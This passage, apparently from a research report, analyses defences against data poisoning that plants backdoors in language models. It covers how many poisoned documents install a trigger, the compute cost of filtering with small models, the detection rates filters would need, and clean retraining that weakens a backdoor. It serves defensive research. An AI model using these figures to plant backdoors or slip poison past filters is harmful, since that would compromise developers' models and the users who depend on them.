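Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, but their result suggests that a small model does not need more poison than a large one. This is encouraging for a defender who wants to inspect the data with a small model, because that model may well learn the same backdoor and show it in its features. A defender could also use small models to estimate how much leftover poison is safe, at least for this kind of attack.

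However, the small model would have to train on all of the large model's data. A model with 600 million parameters normally needs about 12 billion tokens. If the defender drew those at random from the large model's 260 billion, the sample would include only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents. That is far fewer than the 100 that failed to install the backdoor, so the small model would not learn the trigger.

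Training the small model on the full dataset still takes fairly little compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the small model would need about 5% as much as the large one. Scoring every document afterwards would take perhaps another 1.5%. But training a small model on this much data goes well beyond the range that Souly and colleagues tested. Their smallest model got at most about 24 billion tokens, twice its usual amount, and the full dataset is more than ten times as large.

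Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens requires about 2 × 10²² operations. That is about 45,000 GPU-hours if an A100 card sustains 40% of its maximum speed. One round of filtering and retraining with the full-size model would roughly double that total, while using a 600-million-parameter model to inspect the data would add less than 3,000 hours.

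The poison is also extremely rare at this scale. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so if clean documents are about as long, roughly one document in 620,000 is poisoned. A false positive rate of 0.1% would delete about 155,000 clean documents, which the developer could easily spare. Finding the poison is harder, particularly for a filter that looks for the direction of greatest variation. With a standard deviation of one unit, the distance that Tran and colleagues showed is sufficient for separating poisoned from clean examples is about 11 units for a class with 5% poison, but about 1,900 units for this dataset, which has no classes. Filters that look for isolated examples don't depend on the poison adding much variance, so they may be better suited to such low rates.

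The true positive rate a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker inserts. To leave no more than 100, it has to catch 60% of 250 documents but 99% of 10,000. Adding more clean text does not lower the required rate much, because the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stays nearly the same.

A developer who finds poison after training may not have to start again. Souly and colleagues put a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German into a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data, and they could not explain why.

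Full cycles take much less compute for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples an attack needed changed little.
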